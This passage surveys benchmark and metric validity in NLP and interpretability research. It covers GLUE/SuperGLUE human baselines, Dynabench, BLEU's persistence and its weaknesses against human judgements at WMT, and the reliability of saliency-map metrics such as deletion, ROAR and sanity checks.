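Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured how well people do on GLUE. Crowd workers read brief instructions and practised on 20 examples of each task. They then labelled up to 500 test examples per task, with five workers voting on each. The workers' average score was 87.1. On 24 May 2019 the best model had 83.9, and by early July another had reached 88.4.

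*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019), the successor to GLUE, assembled eight harder tasks. People initially led the best model by nearly 20 points, according to VentureBeat's *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*. Google's T5 + Meena passed the human baseline of 89.8 with a score of 90.2 on 5 January 2021, and Microsoft's DeBERTa scored 90.3 a day later, as Endicott reported in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*.

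Beating these baselines meant less than it seemed to. One GLUE task asks whether two questions from Quora mean the same thing, and BERT beat the crowd workers by 89.3 per cent to 80.4. BERT had learned from 364,000 labelled pairs, whereas the workers had seen 20. Nangia and Bowman also struggled to write short instructions that matched the official labels. On such a task, a model can outscore people who use their own judgement by learning how the original labellers usually answered.

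GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of inference examples written by experts. By the time the best model had passed the human baseline on the main benchmark, performance on this set was still 0.42 on a correlation scale, compared with 0.80 for people.

Wang and colleagues chose the SuperGLUE tasks largely for their difficulty. From about 30 proposals, they dropped those on which a BERT-based model already did too well. This left models room to improve, but hard tasks can also contain shortcuts. The team also required an automatic metric that agreed well with human judgement, which excluded some tasks in which a model writes text. As a result, better writing did not raise a model's SuperGLUE score.

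### How the choice of tasks affects the ranking

*The Benchmark Lottery* re-ranks about 55 models using subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. Across the 70 possible subsets of four tasks, six different models came first, and there were almost 60 different top-three rankings.

Chance probably accounts for some of this. Many of the models were variants of the Transformer, so I would expect their scores to differ only slightly.

 

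Some of the tests are also very small. One has 146 examples, so the score of a model that gets 90 per cent right has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. But the same instability appears on benchmarks in other areas. On a suite of 19 image tasks, a different model ranked first in each of the three task categories.

The choice of tasks may also have favoured one kind of network. Seven of GLUE's nine tasks require a model to compare two texts. *The Benchmark Lottery* points out that this suits Transformers, which can relate each word in one text to each word in the other, and suggests that different tasks might have encouraged work on convolutional networks, an older design. This is a conjecture about what researchers would have done, but the pressure to use GLUE is better documented. *The Benchmark Lottery* examined the papers on improving pretrained language models that had more than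 500 citations and found that all of them reported GLUE results.

### Bowman and Dahl's four criteria

By 2021 the leading models had little room left to improve on either benchmark, but they still failed simple tests of the same skills. In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) proposed four criteria for a good benchmark. They believed that no existing benchmark for a difficult, broad language task met all four.

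The first is validity. A model that clearly beats another on the benchmark should also beat it on any other reasonable test of the same task in the same kind of text. The data must therefore cover the full range of relevant language and contain too few giveaway clues for a model to approach human scores without the intended skill.

The second is reliable labels. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that about 20 per cent of examples across several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. Benchmark makers can discard such examples or ask models to predict how people's answers divide.

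The third is statistical power, the ability to detect a real difference between models. A few thousand examples are usually enough to detect an improvement from 80 to 81 per cent, but detecting one from 98 to 98.1 per cent takes about a hundred times as many. Bowman and Dahl estimate that 500,000 inference examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million, even on optimistic assumptions.

The fourth is that a benchmark should not reward harmful social bias. They suggest separate bias tests alongside the main score, but concede that publishing norms would also have to change. SuperGLUE already required researchers to run a gender-bias test, but most papers left out the result.

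### Dynabench: examples that fool current models

Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, tried a different remedy. On their online platform, people write examples they hope a current model will get wrong, and see the model's answers immediately. Other people check that the examples are valid. Researchers then train a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and people try to fool it in the next round.

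Across the first four tasks, people fooled the models in 33 to 44 per cent of attempts. Models that scored over 90 per cent on the standard inference datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, could not exceed 50 per cent on the second and third rounds of ANLI, an earlier dataset made in the same way. Each ANLI example cost about $1 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI.

Bowman and Dahl object that the resulting data depend on the model people were trying to fool. Suppose models A and B each get 10 per cent of ordinary examples wrong, but their mistakes are unrelated. If a test set contains only examples that fooled A, A scores zero and B scores about 90 per cent, although they are equally good. A researcher could therefore top the leaderboard with a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. The test set may also lack areas of language that A already handles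 well, so it would not show whether a later model handled them badly. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) adds that people may concentrate on a few weaknesses of one model and give rare cases too much weight.

Kiela and colleagues accept much of this. They recommend having people try to fool several models of different designs at once, and testing new models on every earlier round as well as on ordinary test sets. They note that results on ANLI did not differ dramatically between models, which suggests the dependence was not yet severe. But they admit that no one can account for models that do not exist yet. Bowman and Dahl see a place for occasional competitions to fool models, as long as a conventional benchmark remains the everyday measure.

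HANS avoids part of this problem because its designers started from a suspected shortcut instead of one model's mistakes. But such a test can only detect shortcuts that someone has already thought of.

### Benchmark practice by 2025

Researchers still do not routinely check whether benchmarks are valid. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 per cent of the papers gave any evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Most papers defined the ability they were testing, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

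These figures depend on the reviewers' judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review.

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. They recommend controlling for unrelated skills that affect the score and examining whether a model's errors reflect a lack of the intended ability or something else. The hypothesis-only classifier is a check of this kind that is easy to run, and in 2018 Poliak and colleagues had already urged researchers to report its results with every new inference dataset.

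## BLEU in machine translation: how a weak metric stayed in place, and what loosened its hold

Unlike SuperGLUE's designers, translation researchers could not drop writing tasks that no automatic metric scored well, because writing text is all their systems do. Most sentences have many good translations, so a program cannot score a translation by checking whether it matches a single right answer. From the early 2000s, researchers mostly relied on BLEU, a metric that an IBM team published in 2002. By 2006 critics had shown that BLEU could rank systems wrongly, and during the 2010s other researchers proposed more than a hundred alternatives, but researchers kept using BLEU in nearly every paper.

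### How BLEU scores a translation

BLEU measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also appear in a reference, which is a human translation of the same text. Suppose the reference is "The minister refused to attend the meeting", and two systems produce:

- A: The minister would not go to the meeting
- B: The minister agreed to attend the meeting

A is a good paraphrase, and B means the opposite of the reference. A simplified version of BLEU counts only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Five of A's eight words appear in the reference, as do two of its seven pairs ("the minister" and "the meeting"). BLEU takes the geometric mean of these shares, so A scores √(5/8 × 2/7) = 0.42. B matches six of its seven words and four of its six pairs, so it scores √(6/7 × 4/6) = 0.76.

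The full metric also counts sequences of three and four words, and it adds up the matches over the whole test set before taking the mean. Without a correction, a system could score well by writing very little, because the words in the output "The minister" all appear in the reference in the same order. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty. If the output has c words and the reference has a larger number, r, BLEU multiplies the score by e^(1 − r/c). For "The minister" this factor is e^(1 − 7/2), or about 0.08. Scores run from 0 to 1, but researchers usually multiply them by 100 and report them as points.

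### Early failures

Real systems produce pairs like A and B. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) gives an example from a 2005 NIST competition. In the reference translation, an Iranian named Kharazi was going to boycott a conference because Jordan's king had accused Iran of meddling in Iraq. One system produced a translation saying that he "will not attend the conference because of the statements" by the king. Another produced "Kharazi's statements to the conference because of the Jordanian King", omitting the boycott. Two judges gave the first translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for preserving the meaning, and the second 3 and 2.

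The table shows how many sequences in each sentence matched at least one of four references, counting punctuation marks as words. The last column is the geometric mean of the four shares, without the brevity penalty.

| Translation | Single words | Pairs | Threes | Fours | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 24 of 31 | 19 of 30 | 15 of 29 | 12 of 28 | 0.57 |
| Worse | 27 of 30 | 20 of 29 | 15 of 28 | 10 of 27 | 0.59 |

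BLEU also does little to check word order. Callison-Burch and colleagues took an output of 18 words and punctuation marks and divided it into eight blocks, keeping together the pairs that matched a reference translation. Rearranging the blocks into any of the 8! = 40,320 possible orders would not lower the score, though nearly all of those orders are gibberish.

In the 2005 competition, such errors did not cancel out over the whole test set. The Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. It was unusual because English speakers had chosen among the computer's suggested phrases and edited the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of one type, trained on the same texts. BLEU scores accounted for 87 per cent of the variation in the judges' ratings of meaning among those six, but 14 per cent when the human-edited entry was included.

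Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared Systran, a program built on hand-written rules, with a statistical system trained on so little data that its BLEU score was only just above Systran's. Three judges rated 300 translations from each system, and Systran did far better than its BLEU score implied. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing systems with very different designs.

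### How outliers made BLEU look better

The main defence of BLEU was its correlation with human ratings. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) re-examined that correlation using data from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), an annual event where people rate competing systems. For English–German, the correlation over 22 systems was 0.97. Two of those systems were much worse than the others, and almost any metric gives a terrible system a low score. One or two distant points can produce a high correlation even if the rest show no pattern. Without the two outliers, BLEU's correlation fell to 0.81. For English–Kazakh, removing outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

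Two newer metrics that compare meanings with neural networks, YiSi-1 and ESIM, kept correlations of about 0.9 for both language pairs. The English–German correlation of a third, YiSi-2, fell from 0.92 to −0.01, which shows how misleading the original figures could be. Outliers did not always raise BLEU's correlation. For Gujarati–English, removing one increased it from 0.83 to 0.97, because BLEU had scored a bad system too highly.

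Researchers mostly use a metric to decide whether a new system beats an old one. Most papers reported gains of one or two BLEU points, but Mathur and colleagues found that gains of this size matched an improvement in human judgments only about half the time. Even when two systems differed by three to five points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. People also judged one system better in about half of the pairs with no statistically significant difference in BLEU, so a researcher who trusted the score could discard a good idea.

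Newer metrics made fewer mistakes, but they were not independent checks. More than half of the wrong decisions that any one of the five main metrics made were shared by all five.

### What kept BLEU in place

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers that compared translation systems, published at the main computational linguistics conferences between 2010 and 2020. BLEU scores appeared in 98.8 per cent of them. In 74.3 per cent, and in 82.1 per cent of those from 2019 and 2020, BLEU was used with no other metric and no human evaluation. Over the same decade, researchers proposed at least 108 new metrics, which they had shown to agree better with human judges. Of these metrics, 89 per cent never appeared in a translation paper at those conferences, other than the papers that proposed them.

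This habit could change a paper's conclusion. At WMT in 2020, NiuTrans scored 1.1 BLEU points higher than Tohoku-AIP-NTT on Japanese–English, a statistically significant difference. But Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored slightly higher on chrF, a metric that compares sequences of characters instead of words, and human judges ranked it first.

Researchers wanted an automatic metric because human evaluation is slow and expensive, whereas a computer can calculate BLEU almost for free once someone has written the reference translations. Cost doesn't explain why they kept BLEU, though, because chrF costs no more.

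Marie and colleagues assume that researchers also wanted to compare their results with older ones, and their count of papers partly supports this. In 2019 and 2020, nearly 40 per cent of papers compared their systems with scores copied from earlier papers, which is possible only if everyone uses the same metric. But copying was rare before 2015, even though nearly every paper already used BLEU, so it cannot explain how BLEU became dominant. Researchers may simply have felt they knew how much a one-point difference in BLEU meant.

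The copied scores were often not comparable, because BLEU depends on how software splits a text into words. Marie and colleagues changed only this kind of processing and raised one system's score from 25.5 to 27.8, a larger increase than most papers reported as progress. The tool SacreBLEU has provided a standard calculation since 2018, but even in 2020 some papers copied scores without using it.

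The evidence for pressure from reviewers is one quotation, from a reviewer for a 2017 conference who was "rather suspicious" of a paper that gave results on another metric, METEOR, "and no BLEU". So such requests did happen, but Marie and colleagues did not count them.

### Whether BLEU shaped the systems as well as the papers

BLEU affected how researchers built their systems. Most of the six statistical entries in the 2005 comparison used a procedure that adjusts a system's settings to maximize its BLEU score on sample texts. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) describe BLEU as both a common training objective and the standard measure of quality.

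It is harder to tell whether BLEU led the field to abandon better approaches. Callison-Burch and colleagues listed approaches that had failed to raise BLEU scores, including attempts to make systems distinguish between the senses of a word or use grammatical structure, and suggested that human judges re-evaluate some of them. BLEU could easily have missed such improvements, but the ideas may also not have worked.

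The decline of rule-based translation is also ambiguous evidence of BLEU's influence. BLEU underrated Systran, and by 2016 few rule-based systems entered WMT. But Mathur and colleagues note that human judges by then also preferred most of the statistical systems. BLEU did not keep the statistical systems in place either, since neural networks replaced them within a few years.

### Concentration across machine learning

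In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (2021), Bernard Koch and colleagues looked for a similar pattern beyond translation, in machine learning as a whole. Using records from Papers with Code, a website that tracked which datasets each paper used, they measured how evenly researchers working on a task spread their work over the available datasets. Between 2015 and 2020, work on the same task became concentrated on fewer datasets. Many of these had been built for other tasks, and a few elite institutions had produced the most popular ones.

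In their 2024 history of AI research, which combines interviews with computational analysis, Koch and Peterson blame benchmarking for what they call an "epistemic monoculture". *Position* summarises this as a system that favours certain tasks and sidelines other goals. According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, the problems Koch lists include privacy and copyright violations, harm to badly paid data workers and heavy energy use. None of these lowers an accuracy score. Koch and Peterson also credit benchmarking with clear goals and easy entry for newcomers, the benefits that Liberman described.

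Concentration need not be a bad sign. Researchers may share a dataset because it is the best one, or because a common test helps them settle arguments. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning once carried a stigma. In his view it took striking results on ImageNet, a benchmark that other researchers understood, to change their minds. Here a dominant benchmark helped an unpopular approach to win acceptance. This is compatible with Koch and Peterson's argument, because a benchmark can help any method that scores well on it, however unfashionable, and still do nothing for goals that it does not measure. (As with SuperGLUE, a different choice of tasks might also have produced a different winner.)

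We can't tell from counts of dataset use whether researchers chose a dataset for its quality or out of habit. The evidence on BLEU is better because people had repeatedly measured how good the metric was. They found that better metrics were available, but most researchers ignored them.

### A contest for the metrics

Most of those measurements come from WMT, which began as a workshop in 2006. That year, 14 teams translated between English and three other European languages. Koehn and Monz (2006), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation between European Languages*, scored the translations with BLEU and had people rate them for fluency and meaning. A separate contest for metrics followed in 2007. Researchers submit metrics, the organisers apply them to that year's translations, and the metrics that agree best with the human ratings win.

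*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the main competition now collects new texts every year, so that systems are unlikely to have seen them in training. For 2025, the English texts included opinion articles from February, social media posts from March and April, and a story published online in April. For most languages, annotators marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. Human ratings can also be unreliable. The correlation between annotators was only 0.23 for English–Chinese, compared with 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic.

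The 2025 results also showed a new weakness in scoring translations against a human reference. The references were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs, and a metric like BLEU lowers a system's score for departing from the reference even when the system's translation is better.

For a long time the metrics contest hardly affected BLEU's popularity. According to Mathur and colleagues, other metrics had beaten BLEU in every round, yet the share of papers relying on BLEU alone was higher at the end of the 2010s than over the decade as a whole. Practice has changed since then, but the count by Marie and colleagues stops in 2020, so the evidence for the change comes from examples. In 2025, the WMT organisers based their automatic ranking on language models used as judges and on learned metrics, which are neural networks trained on past human ratings to predict new ones. They used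 chrF++, a variant of chrF, for two languages in which nobody had shown the learned metrics to be reliable.

BLEU remains in use mainly for low-resource languages. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) still reports results from a WMT task in BLEU and chrF++. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) left two neural metrics out of its comparison because they gave nearly the same score to Fongbe systems that people had rated very differently, though it compared only three systems per language. By contrast, *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026) found that two learned metrics agreed with human judges much better than BLEU did, although neither had been trained on ratings of Esperanto. For translation from Spanish into Esperanto, BLEU's agreement with the judges was close to random.

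### Tuning systems to the learned metrics

In the 2025 metrics contest, BLEU unexpectedly beat some of the metrics meant to replace it. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports the metrics' agreement with human judges on which of two systems is better overall and on which of two translations of the same passage is better.

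| Metric | How it works | Agreement on systems | Agreement on passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language model asked for a rating | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| chrF | overlap of character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | overlap of word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | neural network trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-src | control that never sees the translation | 0.509 | 0.193 |

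Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including harder texts, longer passages and a wider range of languages. Another possible cause is that developers had started tuning their systems to the learned metrics. A developer can generate many translations of a passage and keep the one that a metric scores highest, or use the metric's score as a reward in training. Both methods favour good translations, but also ones that the metric scores too highly. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that select their output this way.

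The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in that automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human judges placed it considerably below the best systems, and Kocmi and colleagues cite this difference as evidence that automatic scores are biased. The judges still put it in the top group of its category (small models with public weights) for ten language pairs.

To examine how such tuning affected the metrics contest, Lavie and colleagues analysed entries that "hill-climb metrics", repeating the comparison on a selection of the systems. On this selection, COMET-22's agreement with human judges rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's barely changed, from 0.770 to 0.769, leaving the two almost level. The excluded systems may have differed in other ways, so this is not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that BLEU did relatively well in 2025 partly because developers had stopped tuning their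 systems to it.

Some developers now use language models instead of learned metrics to judge translations. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, cites the 2025 contest as evidence that learned metrics no longer track human ratings well, and scores the model's translations with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 2025 results support this choice for comparing whole systems, but on single passages, GPT-4.1's scores matched human ratings less closely than BLEU's did.

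Other developers already use such judges to choose their systems' outputs. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, generate several translations of each passage, have language models compare them in pairs, and submit the one that wins most often. If these judges also become the standard way to score systems, their scores could become inflated, as the learned metrics' scores did.

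These problems affect WMT too. In 2025 the automatic ranking determined which systems, usually about 18 per language pair, received human ratings, so human judges might never have seen a good system that the metrics underrated. The metrics contest invites researchers to write examples that current metrics misjudge, as WMT (2026) did again for its October round. In 2025 such examples showed that metrics could still overrate fluent text that had little to do with the original. The 2026 findings, cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), are subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators".

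All of this depends on human ratings, which remain hard to get. In July 2026 WMT removed English–Korean from the metrics contest because it could not get ratings for that pair, and English–Japanese because it might not be able to get them.

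## Saliency maps: an earlier interpretability subfield that competed on disputed metrics

Translation researchers could show that BLEU was weak because people can tell a good translation from a bad one. People can't judge a saliency map in the same way, because it should mark the parts of an image that mattered to the network, which may not be the parts that would matter to a person. Researchers have proposed many ways of drawing saliency maps and several metrics for ranking them, and have disagreed about the metrics for most of the past decade.

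The simplest method, the gradient, calculates how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Integrated gradients adds up these gradients over a series of versions of the image, from plain black to the original. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses one of the network's last layers to mark broad regions of the image.

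### Pointing, deleting and inserting

The pointing game checks whether the highest point on a saliency map falls inside a box that people have drawn around the object. If it does so in 80 of 100 car photographs, the method scores 80 per cent for cars. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) objects that a network might recognise a car partly by the road underneath it. A map that correctly had its highest point on the road would then be counted as a miss.

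Deletion is one of two proposed metrics that do not depend on human labels. It removes pixels from an image, starting with those the saliency map ranks highest, and tracks the probability the network gives its original answer. If the map is right, the probability should drop quickly.

Suppose a network gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 of showing a goldfish. Divide the photograph into five equal patches: the fish's head, its body, its tail, some water and some gravel. Map A ranks the patches in that order. Map B ranks the water and gravel first, then the head, body and tail. Removing the patches one at a time might give these probabilities:

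| Patches removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Map B | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The deletion score is the area under the curve through these points. Each step covers a fifth of the image and the first point has half weight, so map A scores 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.25. Map B scores 0.2 × (0.45 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1) = 0.53. Lower scores are better, so map A ranks above map B.

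Insertion instead starts from an image with the detail removed and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so a larger area under the curve is better.

Removing a pixel means giving it another value, which someone has to choose. For deletion, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour, because a good classifier can usually still recognise an image when a small region is blurred. For insertion, they started from a blurred copy of the photograph, because on a plain background the edges of the inserted region can look like an object, and the network might classify an oval region as a balloon.

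### Methods and metrics from the same papers

The paper that proposed these two metrics also proposed a saliency method, RISE, which scored best on both. RISE applies thousands of random masks to an image, one at a time, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those under which the network remains confident. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion. The next best method, LIME, scored 0.122 and 0.694.

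RISE and the two metrics all work by hiding parts of an image and recording the effect on the output, so RISE was likely to do well on them. The pointing game is a more independent test. On it, RISE beat all its rivals with VGG16, an older network, and came close to the best with ResNet-50.

Several other metrics came from papers that also introduced a saliency method. Petsiuk and colleagues took the pointing game from one such paper. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) traces the idea of removing pixels in order of importance to another, by Bach and colleagues (2015). *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) introduced both a way of drawing detailed maps and a "Compact Activation Score" for judging them.

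Sometimes a method and the metric used to score it are nearly the same calculation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) applies deletion and insertion to language models, removing words instead of pixels. It notes that one method, Value Zeroing, should in theory get the best possible scores if the metric tracks changes in probability, because the method measures those same changes.

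Researchers can also choose which metric to emphasise. *Look at the Variance!* (2021) reports deletion in its main text and calls insertion less relevant. On insertion, RISE scored higher than the paper's new method in all four comparisons (0.546 to 0.370 in the first). *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) also favours deletion, on which its own method leads, and acknowledges that RISE does better on insertion. The preference for deletion suited both papers' methods, although both also give a serious reason for it: deletion starts from a real photograph, whereas insertion starts from a very unnatural image.

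Even one metric can produce opposite rankings. In the original test on ResNet-50, RISE beat Grad-CAM on insertion by 0.727 to 0.677. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, started from a blank image instead of a blurred one, and Grad-CAM beat RISE by 0.563 to 0.480. (The two tests may differ in other details as well.)

### What deleted pixels do to a network

Blanking out half the pixels in a photograph produces an image unlike anything in a normal training set. If the network's predicted probability then drops, the removed pixels may have been important evidence, or the network may just handle such unfamiliar images poorly.

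Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much accuracy a network loses because images with pixels removed differ from its training data. They replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7 to 0.5 per cent. New copies of the network, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.5 per cent. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information needed to classify the photographs, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

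The replacement value also affects which method scores best. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) compared more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and found that the deletion ranking changed greatly with the replacement value. They prove that this can happen even with a linear model. Suppose the output is 3a + b, where a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so b looks more important. But adding a small amount of noise to a changes the output three times as much as adding the same amount to b, so a looks more important. Zeroing therefore favours methods that take account of an input's size, such as integrated gradients, while noise favours the plain gradient.

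Insertion rankings were more stable because methods earned about 80 per cent of their insertion score while the image was still very unnatural. This supports the complaint about insertion in the 2021 and 2022 papers, although the preferred metric in those papers has less stable rankings. Picard and colleagues wanted replacement pixels that remove information but leave an image that the network processes much like a natural one. None of the existing replacements they tested did both, so they designed a new one for each network, which improved the trade-off.

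*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, lists two choices that matter besides replacement values: how large a region to remove at each step, and whether to track the network's confidence in its own answer or in the correct one.

### ROAR: remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR to distinguish two reasons a network might do worse when pixels are removed: the images have lost information, or they no longer resemble the images it was trained on. For every training and test image, the researcher draws a saliency map and replaces the top-ranked pixels, say 50 per cent of them, with the average colour. The researcher then trains a new network on the altered training images and tests it on the altered test images. If the maps identified the pixels that matter, the new network should do badly.

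This takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three datasets at five levels of removal, and trained five networks for each combination. The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than choosing pixels at random. Two methods that average many noisy versions of a map, VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, did far better.

Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network is not the one the map explains. If two regions of an image contain the same information and the original network used only one of them, the new network can learn to use the other. Accuracy then stays high after the first region is removed, even though the map was right to mark it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing many levels of removal, so that a sudden drop in accuracy reveals the duplicated information.

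ROAR also rewards blurry maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred saliency maps with a standard filter that had no access to the network or the image, so the blurring could not add information about the network. It still improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and the result on ROAD, a later variant meant to fix some of ROAR's faults, in 78 of 81.

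The likely cause is the shape of the removed areas. Song and colleagues removed half of each bird photograph without using the network to choose which pixels to remove. Retrained networks still got 71.0 per cent right when the missing pixels were scattered, but only 28.2 per cent when they formed a single rectangle. A network can fill in scattered gaps from neighbouring pixels, but a rectangle may hide the whole bird. This may explain part of the success of VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that both tended to remove whole objects.

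Researchers had already seen this effect when comparing their own methods with others. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), a new method performed slightly worse than Grad-CAM and another method with smooth maps. Smoothing the new method's maps made it perform as well as both.

### Randomising the network

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test that doesn't require deleting pixels. A network stores what it learns in numbers called weights, so replacing the weights with random numbers ought to change a map that explains what the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers one after another, starting from the output, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise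 the labels.

The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from the two failed methods hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines without using a network. Such maps can look convincing because people expect the evidence for a bird to be at its outline.

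Whether integrated gradients passes the test depends on how the researcher compares the maps. After randomisation, the bird was still visible in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their values stayed similar. But the signs, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the answer, were scrambled. When Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs, the correlation between the old and new rankings dropped to about zero almost at once.

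*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) confirms that the comparison matters and finds that how the weights are randomised also matters. In its experiments, every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to the randomisation. Guided backpropagation modifies them, so the original finding about it held up.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) makes a deeper objection, that the result depends on the task. In a photograph of one bird on a plain background, there is little else to highlight, so a trained network and a random one may both produce maps of the bird. The paper therefore uses images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation passed this check, because its maps marked the relevant object and looked different from a random network's maps. The paper concludes that this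 kind of check gives no reason to prefer the plain gradient over guided backpropagation.

I think the original test still supports a narrower conclusion. If a method draws the same map for a trained network and a random one, that map cannot tell anyone what the training did. But one failure does not prove that the method is useless on every task. Passing proves even less, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless speckle would also pass. (Researchers have since run similar checks on sparse autoencoders.)

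### How reliable the metrics are

Tomsett and colleagues tested saliency metrics with techniques psychologists use to check personality and ability tests. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, applied four saliency methods and an edge detector to all 10,000 test images, and checked whether a metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector. A method's average score is therefore a poor guide to which map to trust for a particular image.

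The metrics also gave conflicting results. One, like deletion, measures how fast the output falls as the top-ranked pixels are removed. Another changes pixels one at a time and correlates each pixel's effect with its importance in the map. Across images, the correlation between these two metrics ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Rankings also depended on the order of removal. A method that multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value ranked first of the five when the most important pixels were removed first and replaced with the average colour. It ranked last when the least important pixels were removed first, a test in which a good map should leave the output almost unchanged. Tomsett and colleagues used only one network, and they present these results as a warning rather than a general law.

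*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, a tool for systematically testing metrics. It makes tiny changes to the image or the network, which should leave a metric's scores and rankings about the same, and drastic changes, which should alter the scores. It then rates the metric on how well it meets these expectations, with 1 as a perfect result.

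| Metric | What it measures | MetaQuantus score on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-flipping | fall in output as top-ranked pixels change | 0.698 |
| Weight randomisation | change in the map when weights are random | 0.697 |
| Pointing game | whether the peak falls on the labelled object | 0.537 |
| Faithfulness correlation | match between pixel importance and effect on output | 0.480 |

None of the ten metrics they tested scored close to 1. The two at the top of this table scored highest, but MetaQuantus measures only reliability. Hedström and colleagues point out that nobody can establish validity without knowing the correct map. A metric that always favoured blurry maps could be very reliable without being valid.

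### Training directly on the score

A few research groups now treat the metrics as goals. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) makes the insertion and deletion metrics differentiable and adds them to the training objective. *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that learns to rank image parts by importance, and compares it with other methods mainly on deletion and insertion.

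Zhang and McMillan tried this to see what would go wrong. For each image, their optimiser adjusts a series of masks to raise the network's output at every stage of the insertion curve. To test whether the network was reaching its answer in the usual way, they identified the internal channels that had supported its answer on the intact photograph, switched them off, and measured how much of the insertion score remained. The table gives results for ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

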